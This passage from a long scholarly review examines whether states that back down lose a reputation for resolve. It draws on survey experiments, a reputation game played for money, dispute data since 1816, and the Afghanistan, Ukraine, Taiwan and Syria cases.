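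In *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, Takei (2025) tested the effect of a named country's record experimentally, though the record was one of breaking promises of peace. In May 2024, 1,515 American adults read that either China or Japan had announced a massive military build-up in the 2030s. Half also read that the build-up departed from the country's earlier commitment to a peaceful rise (China) or military restraint (Japan). Respondents then rated how likely they were to believe the country's future commitments.

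| Country building up its forces | Change in belief after reading of the broken commitment (4-point scale) | Change in the share likely to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| China | −0.40 | −18 percentage points |
| Japan | −0.16 | −5 percentage points, possibly due to chance |

Everyone assigned to China read about the same build-up, so the loss of belief came from the breach rather than the weapons. The larger loss for China fits Mercer's theory, since Americans may welcome a stronger Japan and therefore attribute its build-up to circumstance. It also fits Copeland's objection to Mercer, that people make excuses for their own team. An experiment could distinguish between the two explanations by having Japan break a promise in a way Americans disliked, such as abandoning a joint defence plan.

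### Reasoning about the other side's beliefs

In all of these studies, an observer learns about a state and changes its opinion of that state. In a real dispute, the state also knows that the observer has been watching. In *Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining*, Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul (2021) argue that most work on reputation leaves this out and so misses much of the effect.

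Suppose a defender stood firm in its last dispute and now faces a new challenger:

1. The challenger raises its estimate that the defender will resist by 10 percentage points.
2. The defender knows this and expects the challenger to be more cautious. Standing firm now looks less dangerous, so the defender becomes more willing to do it.
3. The challenger realises this and raises its estimate by another 5 points.
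4. The defender expects still more caution, the challenger adds another 2.5 points, and so on.

The increases add up to

10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 20 points.

The first 10 points are the ordinary effect of the record, and the other 10 come from higher-order beliefs. (The numbers are invented.) This is why Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul describe resolve as interdependent, meaning that each side's resolve depends on the other's. That is a different claim from the interdependence of one state's commitments.

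They developed a way to estimate the higher-order share and applied it in a survey experiment on quasi-elites, people who are closer to decision-makers than the general public is but do not make the decisions themselves. Past conduct strongly affected perceived resolve, and higher-order beliefs accounted for 40% to 70% of the effect. The full effect was therefore about 1.7 to 3.3 times as large as the first step alone.

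An effect of this size would change the worked example at the start. That calculation included only the first step, and a challenger with equal gains and losses attacked after a retreat only if transfer was above 0.84. A transfer of about 0.50 would be enough if higher-order beliefs supplied 40% of the total effect, and about 0.25 if they supplied 70%. A retreat could then encourage challengers in disputes that only loosely resemble the first. However, the shares come from one experimental setting, and nobody knows whether they hold for governments.

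A challenger that learns nothing from a retreat might still push again because it believes that the defender feels discredited and expects to be pushed. Even if Soviet leaders did not judge American and British officials by their past conduct, knowing how much those officials worried about their reputation could have affected what Moscow expected them to do.

The second step can also offset part of the first, if the challenger expects a government that has retreated to be tougher next time, as Jervis argued it should. The direction of the effect depends on whether looking weak makes a government more afraid of the next confrontation or more determined to win it. Both reactions are plausible, and a leader could have both at once.

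### A game with money at stake

Survey participants lose nothing if they misjudge a country. In *The Effect of Repeated Play on Reputation Building*, by contrast, Tingley and Walter (2011) had Princeton students play for points they could exchange for money. The students earned between $18 and $30 each for a little under an hour.

Each defender faced a series of entrants, who decided one after another whether to challenge it. If an entrant stayed out, the defender earned 300 points and the entrant 95. If the entrant challenged, an "uncommitted" defender earned 160 points by yielding and 70 by fighting. One defender in three was "committed", meaning it earned more by fighting than by yielding. Entrants knew these odds and could see how the defender had answered every earlier challenge, but they did not know which type they faced.

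An uncommitted defender that fights gives up 90 points (160 − 70) but gains 140 (300 − 160) for each later entrant that stays away as a result. Fighting the first entrant is therefore worthwhile if it deters just one of the others.

Some sessions had four entrants per defender and others had eight, and each group played the whole sequence four times. Standard game theory predicts that defenders will fight more at the start of the longer game, because they have more future entrants to impress. Entrants should anticipate this and stay out. The players did something else:

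| | Prediction | What players did |
|---|---|---|
| First entrant, four-entrant game | About 36% challenge | More than 80% challenged |
| First entrant, eight-entrant game | None challenge | The vast majority challenged |
| Uncommitted defenders facing the first of eight entrants | All fight | Most yielded |
| Uncommitted defenders near the end | Yield more and more often | Those with an unbroken record kept fighting until the second-to-last entrant |

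Entrants were significantly more likely to challenge a defender that had backed down before. From about the third entrant onwards, a defender that had never backed down tended to deter challenges. The entrants had no other information about the defender, so this is good evidence that its past conduct changed their decisions.

The rules made a retreat unusually revealing, though. A committed defender had no reason to yield, so a single retreat made it almost certain that a defender was uncommitted. Generally resolute governments sometimes retreat, so observers of a real dispute can seldom be this sure. Standing firm revealed less, even in the game. If half of the uncommitted defenders fight, seeing a defender fight raises the chance that it is committed from one in three to one in two.

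Defenders that fought the first entrant earned less in that round but more in later ones. Tingley and Walter take this as evidence that investing in a reputation works. The comparison is harder to interpret than the one for entrants because defenders chose whether to fight. Those who saw the value of fighting early may have played better in later rounds for other reasons.

When other students played the game only once, with no later entrants to impress, uncommitted defenders fought 8% of the time, so the earlier defenders were not fighting simply because they enjoyed it.

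Nearly half of the defenders never tried to build a reputation. Several explained afterwards that yielding earned them the most points, which was true of a single round but not of the whole sequence. Others learned to build one, including a defender who wrote that fighting in the first period would persuade later players to stay away and added, "It took a while to figure out." Even after four repetitions, uncommitted defenders facing eight entrants still yielded to the first about half the time.

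The number of entrants had almost no effect on how much defenders fought, and in the first round they were more likely to yield when they faced eight entrants than when they faced four. This is a problem for Schelling's argument, because the players had the same reason to stand firm as a great power with many commitments and mostly did not act on it, at least at first. If leaders behave like these players, a challenger cannot assume that a defender with a lot to protect will fight harder at the start.

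The game provides some evidence against Press. Committed and uncommitted defenders differed only in what they gained by fighting, so the entrants were using past conduct to estimate interests, which Press would count as evidence for reputation. But the entrants had no other information, whereas a government in a crisis can see ships moving and armies mobilising. The dispute also never changed, so by design what entrants learned in one round applied fully to the next. Because people did learn from a record under these most favourable conditions, it is harder to argue, as Tang does, that such reputations cannot form. The results do not show how much a record would matter to observers who also had better information.

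### From participants to governments

Few leaders take part in experiments, so researchers have looked for signs that leaders reason as other people do. Kertzer and colleagues repeated part of their study with elite decision-makers, who interpreted costly signals much as the American public had and also thought democracies less resolved. That agreement is reassuring about the method, but it concerns signals and types of government, so it is only indirect evidence about how leaders weigh an opponent's record. Chubb and colleagues describe a related experiment with Israeli elites, in which the effect of costly signals depended partly on participants' attitudes to military force. The American public had shown no such differences, so a leader's own views may matter more than the public surveys suggest.

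Tingley and Walter warn against applying their results directly to heads of state, but they doubt that all leaders would play the game better than the students in their experiment. They note that the students had also been through a competitive selection process, to get into Princeton, and that leaders differ in ability and preferences. Some leaders may be too principled to bluff, and others may take as long as the students did to recognize the value of fighting early.

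Governments also make these judgements in groups. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Joshua Kertzer and two co-authors ran a large experiment on how groups assess resolve. Groups tended to judge an adversary more resolved than individuals did, according to Chubb and colleagues. A cabinet might therefore hesitate to exploit an opponent's retreat even if most of its members would individually have judged the opponent weak.

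The time people have to think may also matter. *Shooting From the Hip* (Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer 2025) argues that deterrence appeals to gut feeling, while careful thought leads people towards diplomacy and cooperation. If so, a participant who answers a survey in a few minutes may think more like a deterrence theorist than an official would with a week to decide and a staff to help. A leader who has to respond overnight may think more like the survey participant.

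Researchers also have to decide whether participants read about the past actions of a country or of its current leader. A description can say that a country backed down without saying whether the same leader is still in office. Renshon, Dafoe and Huth found that a leader's own reputation matters more when the leader has more influence over policy.

The largest gap is between what people believe and what they would do. Beliefs and choices changed together in Cebul and colleagues' experiment on assurances, but not in Myrick and Wang's Chinese experiment. Takei's participants lost faith in a country that broke its word but still wanted to cooperate with it on shared problems. A government that thinks less of an opponent may likewise treat it much as before, particularly if challenging it would be dangerous or bring little gain.

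## Do states that back down face more challenges? Evidence from dispute records

Researchers have coded more than two thousand disputes between governments since 1816, so they can check whether states that back down later face more challenges. The records show what governments did when a wrong guess could mean war, a risk that surveys cannot reproduce. But states do not back down at random. A state that yields may be weaker than one that stands firm, and may attract challengers for that reason alone.

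### Repeated crises with the same opponent

Huth (1988), in *Extended Deterrence and the Outbreak of War*, examined 58 cases in which a challenger threatened one state and a defender tried to protect it. The defender's warnings failed more often if it had either backed down or been intransigent in an earlier confrontation with the same challenger. The finding about intransigence counts against the view that toughness deters. Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, reports Huth's reasoning that a challenger once bullied into retreating would be determined not to retreat again. Huth found no effect of the defender's conduct towards other states.

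Other scholars disputed which cases should count. Huth and Bruce Russett counted 34 deterrence successes among the 58, but Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein accepted only 10 of the 58 as proper cases, according to Fearon (2002). Huth and Russett replied in *Testing Deterrence Theory* that confusion over concepts and definitions had magnified the disagreement. To code a case, a researcher has to decide whether the challenger seriously considered attacking and whether the defender tried to stop it, and historians often disagree about both.

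Fearon used the same cases but found a problem with the comparison. Huth's figures did not compare defenders that had yielded with defenders that had stood firm. They compared them largely with defenders that had never faced that challenger before. Fearon re-estimated the effects so that all three kinds of past conduct had this same baseline:

| Defender's conduct in its last crisis with the same challenger | Effect on its next warning, compared with no earlier crisis (logit coefficient) | Standard error |
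|---|---|---|
| Bullied the challenger into backing down | −2.32 | 1.12 |
| Was firm but flexible, and reached a stalemate | −1.21 | 1.09 |
| Gave way on the main issues | −3.01 | 1.44 |

A negative coefficient means that the next warning was less likely to work. All three coefficients are negative, but differences this large among them would arise by chance about one time in three if past conduct had no effect. There was a clearer difference between cases with and without an earlier crisis. Deterrence failed in 18 of the 40 cases with one and in 2 of the 18 without. Fearon's explanation is that an earlier crisis shows the defender is willing to resist over the issue, so a challenger that comes back anyway is hard to deter.

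The failures in the two groups, 2 and 18, add up to 20, but the full data set has 24. If the four missing failures were all in the group with no earlier crisis, that group's failure rate would be 33%, not far below the other group's 45%.

Fearon's reanalysis removes the best early evidence that yielding hurts a defender, but it doesn't show that yielding is harmless. Yielding still had the worst estimated effect of the three, and 58 cases are too few to detect anything but a large difference. Joseph Grieco's results, summarised in *Revisiting Reputation*, were also mixed. Countries that had failed to use force in past crises faced more challenges from the same opponent, while countries that had been defeated faced fewer.

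All of Huth's 58 cases had also already become crises, so they exclude any challenger that the defender's record deterred from starting one. Huth and Russett later studied when challengers start disputes in *General Deterrence between Enduring Rivals* (1993), but only among long-standing rivals. A defender's record should matter most between such rivals, because the opponents, and often the issue, are the same each time.

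### Learning from how a state treats others

Schelling's argument requires challengers to learn from disputes they took no part in. Crescenzi (2007), in *Reputation and Interstate Conflict*, looked for such learning among all pairs of states from 1817 to 2000. He found that how the states in a pair had behaved towards third parties significantly affected the chance of conflict between them.

*Reputation, History, and War* (Crescenzi, Kathman and Long 2007) explains Crescenzi's measure with the example of North Korea watching the United States. American behaviour towards Iraq is a good guide for North Korea because Iraq and North Korea have similar power and policies. American behaviour towards China or Canada is less useful, because China is far stronger and Canada wants such different things.

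For each third country, the measure multiplies its relationship with the United States (from −1, hostile, to 1, cooperative) by how closely its policies resemble North Korea's (−1 to 1) and how closely its power does (0 to 1). With invented figures:

| Third country | Relationship with the US | Similarity of policy | Similarity of power | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | −0.8 | 0.7 | 0.9 | −0.50 |
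| China | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Canada | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The average of the products, −0.16, is the American reputation as North Korea sees it. Britain would weight these countries differently and get a different score.

Crescenzi and colleagues then applied the measure to the outbreak of war and found that war was more likely if either state had a reputation for conflict. They disagree with Schelling's claim that a state needs a reputation for violence to deter enemies. They argue that a violent history reveals a state's resolve but also makes its promises of peace hard to believe, and that the second effect is stronger.

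These results are good evidence that third parties' experience matters, but they concern hostility, not resolve. A country that constantly attacked its neighbours would gain a reputation for hostility and appear in many conflicts, even if nobody dared to challenge it. To test whether toughness deters challenges, researchers have to identify which state started each dispute.

### Who gets challenged after a retreat

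In their 2015 article, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo count each pair of states twice for every year from 1816 to 2001, once with each state as the possible challenger. Who starts a dispute matters because Clare and Danilovic found that, among long-standing rivals, states that had backed down were more likely to start a dispute later. If researchers ignored who started each dispute, they would mistake these attempts to repair a reputation for challenges from others.

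The dispute records cover 2,332 militarised incidents, from threats and border violations to wars. A state gets a bad record when it yields without using force. This record is scored as 1 in the following year, and the score falls by 0.1 a year until it reaches 0. A state must use force and win to get a good record, which fades in the same way.

Other outcomes count as neither, because observers could draw opposite conclusions from them. Egypt lost its 1973 war against Israel, for example, but its decision to fight a stronger enemy showed a good deal of resolve.

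The analysis also took account of the two states' military and economic capabilities, whether they were major powers, democracies, allies or neighbours, and how many disputes the possible target had been in during the previous ten years. The number of past disputes is especially important because a state that is often in disputes has more chances both to yield and to be challenged.

| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
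|---|---|
| Yielded last year, compared with no yielding in ten years | More than 2.5 times as high |
| The same, after allowing for how many disputes the state had been in | More than twice as high |
| The same, counting only challengers that took no part in the earlier dispute | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year: new territorial challenges | More than 15 times as high |
| Yielded over something else: new territorial challenges | No clear effect |
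| No military victory in ten years, compared with a victory last year | 50% higher |

The rise in challenges after a retreat also appeared in a separate data set of international crises. It was slightly larger than the difference between a pair of states that includes a full autocracy and a pair of full democracies. The rise was about the same before and after the leader who had backed down left office, so new leaders seem to inherit their predecessor's record.

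Neither Press nor Mercer would expect states that yield to attract more challenges. Both could explain why victors attract fewer, Mercer because he thinks adversaries learn from firmness, and Press because a military victory is also evidence of power.

The percentages don't show how much a retreat would cost a government, since challenges are rare to begin with. Suppose that a country has 20 possible challengers, none of them involved in its last dispute, and that each has a 0.5% chance of challenging it in any year. It can expect one challenge in ten years. If a retreat raises the risk by 60% and the effect fades by a tenth of its original size each year, the country can expect

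20 × 0.005 × 0.6 × (1 + 0.9 + … + 0.1) = 0.33

extra challenges over the decade.

In the earlier example, the defender lost 10 in fighting for an island worth 1. If fighting prevented a third of a later challenge on average, it would be worthwhile only if the defender would lose more than about 27 per challenge. If half of all challenges succeeded and the defender lost 50 in each successful one, the average loss would be 25 per challenge, and the decision would be very close. A government with more enemies, or more to lose, would have better reason to fight.

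### A middle position on transfer

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo conclude that past conduct matters, most of all in disputes that resemble the earlier one, a position between Schelling's and Press's. Their results suggest that countries outside a dispute learn from it, but less than those involved, and that backing down over trade or over a change of government abroad is weak evidence of whether a state will defend its borders.

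*What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) draws a moderate policy conclusion. They think a reputation is most useful to a country with commitments in many regions, which would struggle with several challenges at once because it cannot concentrate its forces everywhere. But they doubted in 2016 that protecting the American reputation was worth losses like those in Korea, since the United States no longer faced an opponent comparable to the Soviet Union. A reader who regards China as such an opponent could accept their evidence and still favour larger sacrifices.

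### What else could explain the pattern

The most obvious alternative explanation is hidden weakness. A government facing a mutiny or an economic collapse is more likely to back down, and its neighbours may challenge it because it is weak, whatever it did in its last dispute. The index of national capabilities that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo used combines demographic, economic and military factors, so it would often miss such problems. It could easily have missed Russia's weakness during the Bosnian crisis.

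Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo partly addressed this by comparing each pair of states with itself in different years. States that had yielded were still more likely to face a challenge, so permanent differences between countries cannot explain the result, though temporary weakness could. That weakness would have to last for some time after the retreat, but armies and economies often take years to recover.

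The very large effect for territory may have a simpler explanation. Many states have no contested border, but a state that has just yielded over territory had at least one. Other claims on its land may have existed already, and the controls don't account for them. The opponent that won the concession may also return for the rest of what it claimed. A more informative test would compare states that yielded over territory only with states that refused a similar claim.

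Few disputes end with one side plainly yielding, and far more end in stalemate. Focusing on clear cases makes the measure easier to interpret, but it provides little evidence about the partial retreats and face-saving compromises that governments more often consider.

The coding also cannot rule out Sartori's theory, because it does not separate states that gave way at once from states that first threatened war. If states that had made threats faced most later challenges, backing down could have damaged their reputation for honesty rather than for resolve.

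### Why American threats did not become more effective

The United States followed through on its threats for decades, but they did not become more effective. In *It is Time to Drive a Stake into the Heart*, Pfundstein Chamberlain (2016) examined every international crisis involving the United States between 1945 and 2007. She concentrated on compellent threats, which demand that a state change something it is already doing. The United States carried out every such threat that a target defied. Yet targets conceded in 55% of the Cold War crises in which the United States made a compellent threat, and in only 25% of those after 1990.

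She also found that using force against a country did not make it more compliant. The United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, but its later threats failed to make Saddam Hussein admit weapons inspectors. It bombed Libya in 1986, but Gaddafi still refused to halt his forces outside Benghazi in 2011.

This is good evidence against the simple claim that each act of force makes the next threat more effective. But her record contains no retreats, so nobody can tell from it whether the success rate after 1990 would have been even lower if the United States had sometimes backed down. The best-known American retreat since then, over Syria's use of chemical weapons in 2013, falls outside her period, and she would not have counted it anyway because President Obama's "red line" was meant to deter.

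Success rates can also hide the benefits of a strong reputation. Governments that expect a threat may comply before anyone makes it, so the most stubborn ones remain in the data on threats. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo also point out that leaders adjust their demands to the reputation of the state they are dealing with. If a state with a stronger reputation demands twice as much as before and still succeeds half the time, its success rate is unchanged, but it gains twice as much.

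Both studies could be right, because they measure different things. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo asked whether a state that backs down attracts new disputes, while Pfundstein Chamberlain asked whether a superpower with a consistent record gets its way once a crisis has begun.

In her reply, *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Pfundstein Chamberlain distinguishes between a state's willingness to start military action, to bear losses once fighting begins, and to inflict violence on its opponent. The United States can bomb a weak country with little sacrifice, so bombing one proves only that it is willing to start military action. She argues that Saddam expected an American attack in 2003 but doubted that the Americans would bear enough losses or inflict enough violence to overthrow him.

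Like Harvey and Mitton, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo trace this doubt to earlier American conduct. Saddam cited the American withdrawal from Lebanon as evidence that "all strong men have an Achilles heel". Pfundstein Chamberlain accepts that Saddam considered how the United States had performed in past wars. The two sides agree on much of what he believed and why, and disagree mainly about whether to call it reputation. If resolve means accepting the losses of conflict, his belief about the United States was a reputation. The country had one reputation for acting on its threats and another for avoiding casualties.

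Her criticism of the 2015 study is harder to answer. She objects that it records who won and lost earlier disputes, not what anyone believed about the winners and losers. States that are good at winning may face fewer challenges because of that ability rather than a reputation for resolve. This objection is strong for the result on victories but weaker for retreats, because retreats did lower perceived resolve in the conjoint experiment, at least among ordinary Americans.

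Danielle Lupton avoided part of this problem in a 2018 study by measuring how severely a target had responded to a provocation rather than whether it had won. She used crisis records to calculate how long targets then went before facing another dispute. According to her profile in Women Also Know Stuff, a directory of women scholars, leaders who had responded more severely or violently went longer before the same foreign leader challenged them again. States that had responded more severely also gained time, but less consistently than leaders did, and the results depended on how she measured resolve.

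## Does a reputation carry over from one crisis to another? Afghanistan, Ukraine and Taiwan

In the dispute records, states that backed down faced more challenges, even from countries that had taken no part in the dispute. That finding is an average over nearly two centuries, so a government cannot use it to determine whether leaving Afghanistan, or doing too little for Ukraine, makes a Chinese attack on Taiwan more likely. Many commentators are sure that it does. *Taiwan and Ukraine Joined at the Hip*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CEPA, calls success in defending Ukraine "essential to continued deterrence" of a Chinese invasion.

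Myrick and Wang break this kind of claim into three steps. For Ukraine and Taiwan they are:

1. Chinese observers see how the United States responds to Russia and revise their view of American resolve.
2. They use the revised view to predict what the United States would do over Taiwan.
3. Because they now expect something different, they change what they want China to do.

The claim fails if any step fails. As in the worked example, a challenger may expect less resistance after a retreat and still not attack. A survey showing a lower opinion of American resolve is therefore not enough to show that Taiwan is in more danger.

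### What people in China made of Ukraine

In Myrick and Wang's March 2022 experiment, a weak American response lowered perceived resolve but didn't change attitudes toward Taiwan. People may not extend their doubts about American resolve to Taiwan, perhaps because they know that American interests there "dwarf those in Ukraine", as a commentary in War on the Rocks puts it. Or they may extend those doubts to Taiwan but still want the same policy.

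Aksoy, Enamorado and Yang (2024) seem at first to have found the opposite in *Russian Invasion of Ukraine and Chinese Public Support for War*. They ran online experiments in China with 4,008 people in June 2022 and 3,193 in June 2023. Everyone read an excerpt from Xinhua, the state news agency. A control group read about a festival. The others read about the Russian invasion, and some of them also read about the Western response. In 2022 one group learned that President Biden had ruled out sending American troops to fight in Ukraine, and that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had complained that his country was fighting alone.

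Participants then rated their support for using force against Taiwan. The figures below come from the paper's appendix, which weights the answers to match China's internet users:

| What participants read | Change in support, June 2022 (5-point scale) | Change in support, June 2023 (5-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| The invasion only | +0.20 | +0.19 |
| The invasion and Western sanctions | +0.11 | +0.14 |
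| The invasion and Western military aid | +0.02, possibly due to chance | +0.09 |
| The invasion and the Western refusal to fight | +0.03, possibly due to chance | Not tested |

Before weighting, the invasion report raised support for using force against Taiwan by about eight percentage points in both years, from just under 50% in 2022 and from about 57% in 2023. News of military aid removed nearly all of that increase in 2022 but only about half of it in 2023. In the second experiment, news of aid also reduced support for an outright invasion more than support for limited military pressure on the island.

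The two studies are compatible because they varied different things. Myrick and Wang varied the American response, while the increase in the later experiments came from reading about Russia's attack. Reading about the attack made participants more optimistic that force would succeed and more pessimistic about settling disputes peacefully. Participants could reach both conclusions without any opinion about American resolve.

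The closest match to Myrick and Wang's test is the comparison between people who read about Western aid and people who read about the West's refusal to fight. The two groups' support for force against Taiwan differed by only 0.01, so here too the Western response made almost no difference. The match is imperfect because the West was arming Ukraine and refusing to fight for it at the same time, and participants may have already known both.

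News of the refusal also lowered support for force against Taiwan compared with news of the invasion alone. If commitments are interdependent, it should have raised support. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that news of the refusal may have reminded participants of Western military power. If so, news of military aid may have worked in the same way, and the effect of that news is poor evidence that participants had come to think the West more resolute.

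Taiwan may also be a special case. Asked whether China should rely more on military strength in general, people who had read about the refusal scored 0.14 higher than people who had read about the aid, a gap probably not due to chance. Brookings (2026) argues that for the Chinese Communist Party, Taiwan has always been mainly a matter of sovereignty and the regime's legitimacy. Someone who sees the island that way may favour taking it regardless of what they expect the United States to do. Consistent with this, beliefs about the economic and military costs of force explained less than 5% of the invasion report's effect. China's leaders would find those costs harder to ignore than survey respondents do.

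### After the fall of Kabul

The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August 2021, while American troops were still leaving Afghanistan. Chinese state media soon warned Taiwan that in a war its defence would "collapse in hours and US military won't come to help", a line quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Will Afghanistan Hurt U.S. Credibility?*

When Kabul fell, Gallup was already asking people in many countries whether they approved of the job performance of American leaders. *Foreign Policy Failures and Global Attitudes Towards Great Powers* (Myrick and Marble 2026) compared answers from the 30 days before the fall with those from the 30 days after, using 17,258 respondents in 24 countries. Approval dropped by 4.7 percentage points, allowing for trends over time and differences between countries and respondents. A simpler comparison within countries showed a drop of about 3 points. Approval of Russian and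 Chinese leaders did not rise.

Approval differs from perceived resolve, since a respondent could condemn the evacuation as incompetent, or pity the Afghans left behind, and still expect the United States to fight for an ally. Global approval of American leadership had risen by 12 points when Biden replaced Donald Trump that January, and it is hard to believe that this was because people thought Biden more willing to go to war. The question mentioned no other crisis, and the 24 countries did not include China, Russia, Taiwan, Japan or South Korea. The drop shows that the withdrawal hurt America's image, but it is weak evidence for even the first of Myrick and Wang's steps.

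In survey experiments, Kim, Byun and Ko (2024) asked directly how leaving Afghanistan affected the credibility of other American commitments. Americans tended to believe that it would hurt their country's credibility in East Asia, but it did not have that effect on South Korean and Chinese participants. When the researchers added that leaving might let the United States concentrate its forces in East Asia, participants there became more confident in American commitments to the region. Myrick and Marble cite these experiments as the most direct evidence that the withdrawal may have made the United States look more reliable.

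This fits Press's theory, because a retreat in one place can increase the power available in another. It also resembles what he found in the archives, where officials worried about a record that their adversaries hardly mentioned. But because the researchers supplied the reassuring interpretation, their results show that South Koreans accept it when they hear it, not how many would have thought of it on their own.

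The same reasoning complicates the case for arming Ukraine. Doing so may make the United States look resolute while using up weapons and attention that Taiwan could need. The War on the Rocks commentary similarly warns that Washington could give Beijing an advantage by taking on too much in other regions.

Allies may also judge the United States by its reliability, which Henry distinguishes from loyalty in *What Allies Want*. A perfectly loyal United States would have stayed in Kabul, but South Korea mainly needs one that is able and willing to defend Seoul. George Downs and Michael Jones, cited by Harvey and Mitton, make a related argument that after an abandonment, the states with reason to worry are small ones that think their protector values them no more highly than the state it abandoned. South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States and American troops on its soil, so it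 had little reason to see itself as another Afghanistan. Taiwan has no such treaty, but its economic importance still distinguishes it from Afghanistan.

Press objects to theories that limit transfer this much. If a lesson applies only to nearly identical cases, he argues, a government will hardly ever gain enough credibility from fighting to justify it, because such cases are rare. This objection is weaker if lessons also carry over between moderately similar disputes, as the evidence on territory suggests.

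### Syria and the red line

Both sides of the debate also cite the Syrian crisis of 2013 as evidence. President Obama had said in August 2012 that the use of chemical weapons in Syria's civil war would cross a "red line". A year later, the Syrian army killed about 1,400 people near Damascus with sarin, a nerve agent. Obama prepared air strikes and asked Congress to authorise them. Then his secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea, and Syria joined the treaty banning such weapons and gave up its declared stockpile.

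Harvey and Mitton think the threat succeeded because of what the United States had done in earlier crises. Sceptics had insisted that the United States had no real strategic interests in Syria, so by their own theory Assad should have dismissed the threat. American officials promised an "unbelievably small" strike, but the bombing over Kosovo had lasted 78 days. In Harvey and Mitton's account, neither Assad nor Vladimir Putin could be sure that this campaign would stay limited.

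They infer this reasoning from the outcome and quote neither man on Kosovo. American warships were in the eastern Mediterranean, and a Senate committee had approved up to 90 days of military action. Press could say that Assad responded to these current preparations, whatever he remembered about the Balkans.

Harvey and Mitton also use America's reputation to explain both Assad's earlier defiance and his later compliance. They attribute the defiance to America's failure to respond to 11 previous chemical attacks, and the compliance to its wars elsewhere. Unless a researcher can say beforehand which part of a record an adversary will notice, reputation can explain almost any outcome. They recognise this problem and say that future work has to specify how much each influence counts.

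Some doubted that the episode would hurt the United States elsewhere. *Let's Credibilate That Argument* (Farley 2013) called the evidence for interdependence "exceedingly thin" and argued that governments cannot control how friends and enemies read their actions. *Red Line Revisited* (Singh 2016) reports that Obama was "very proud" of his decision not to strike, while Philip Gordon, his former Middle East adviser, thought he should have done so. Observers disagree about whether the United States backed down or made a threat that worked, so the case is a poor test of what happens after a retreat.

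Wyn Bowen, Jeffrey Knopf and Matthew Moran offer a different explanation in *The Obama Administration and Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2020). They argue that coercion depends on the target's motives and on assurances as well as credibility, and that shows of toughness and threats of air strikes were not enough to change Syria's calculations about using chemical weapons. The longer record supports them. Quillen (2026), in *Coercing Syria on Chemical Weapons*, a review of their later book, counts dozens of chemical attacks in a war that lasted until 2024. President Trump bombed a Syrian air base after a sarin attack in April 2017, but a year later Syrian forces used chlorine in Douma.

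Compelling a government to give something up is usually harder than deterring it from acting, because everyone can see it yield. Knopf told Middlebury that in Syria "exactly the opposite happened". The United States got Assad to surrender his declared chemical weapons but failed to stop his chemical attacks. Resolve alone can't explain both outcomes, because the American reputation was the same in each. Assad's motives may explain the difference. Surrendering the declared weapons helped him avoid an American attack, but he was fighting for his survival and had strong reasons to keep using whatever chemicals he had left.

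### What is known about leaders

There is little evidence of what Russian and Chinese leaders privately concluded from these crises. Russian officials openly enjoyed criticising the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, predicted within days of Kabul's fall that Washington would one day abandon its supporters in Ukraine too. Patrushev was close to Putin and explicitly drew a conclusion about Ukraine from Afghanistan, but he did so in public, where it could also discourage Ukrainians.

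Russia invaded Ukraine six months after the withdrawal from Afghanistan, and Senator Roger Wicker later claimed that the withdrawal had given Putin the confidence to do so. However, Russia had already massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, before the Taliban took Kabul. In December, Biden said publicly that he was not considering sending American forces to fight in Ukraine, so Putin did not have to infer this from the withdrawal. The withdrawal might still have affected how united or determined he expected the West to be, and only records of his private discussions could settle the matter.

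The most useful evidence on China comes from specialists. *Can the U.S. Deter China?*, by Medcalf, Mastro and colleagues, discusses a May 2022 article by Zuo Xiying, a professor at Renmin University in Beijing. Zuo thought American deterrence had failed before the invasion of Ukraine, partly because Biden had ruled out force in advance. But he wrote that the sanctions and military aid that followed had "produced a powerful deterrent effect against China with regard to the Taiwan issue".

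Zuo describes all three steps, and in his account the United States gains credibility from Ukraine. Much of his argument, though, is about the damage that sanctions and Western weapons can do, so it concerns American power as well as resolve. He is also only one scholar, and he writes under censorship. His article appeared in a journal whose publisher has links to China's Ministry of State Security, which suggests that officials may have read it. But Hal Brands, one of the experts discussing the article, says that nobody can currently know what Xi Jinping himself thinks.

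State media are a worse guide to what Chinese leaders believe. The *Global Times*, a newspaper run by the Chinese government, said the Afghan withdrawal had "dealt a heavy blow" to American credibility, according to RAND's *Afghanistan Withdrawal Says Little About U.S. Commitments Elsewhere* (2021). Beijing had good reason to spread that message in Taiwan whether or not its leaders believed it. Nine months later, Zuo told Chinese specialists that American policy was deterring their own government.

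## Whose reputation is it: the leader's, the regime's or the state's?

Donald Trump's administration agreed in February 2020 to withdraw from Afghanistan, Joe Biden completed the withdrawal in August 2021, and Trump became president again in January 2025. If leaving Afghanistan damaged a reputation for resolve, foreign governments could doubt the resolve of Trump, of Biden, or of the United States as a whole.

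If a record belongs to the leader, it stops mattering when the leader leaves office. A country can then repair its reputation by replacing the leader who damaged it, and has less reason to fight to protect that reputation. *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* applies this logic to international agreements. Foreign governments refuse to cooperate with a leader caught cheating until that leader leaves office, and citizens remove the leader if doing so is easy enough. If the record belongs to the state, new leaders are judged by their predecessors' retreats, which they may have opposed.

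Inheritance can also be partial, because the same party or officer corps may have chosen both leaders. In the worked example, a retreat lowered expected resistance from 0.65 to 0.47. Let r be the probability that the new leader is exactly as resolved as the old one, and suppose that the challenger otherwise knows nothing about the newcomer. Expected resistance in a similar dispute is then

0.65 − 0.179r.

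A change of leader therefore has the same effect as imperfect transfer, and the two multiply. A challenger with equal gains and losses needs a combined figure of 0.84 to attack after a retreat. If transfer is 0.9 and the leader stays the same, it attacks. If a new leader with r = 0.9 takes over first, the combined figure falls to 0.81 and it does not attack.

### Why rivals test new leaders

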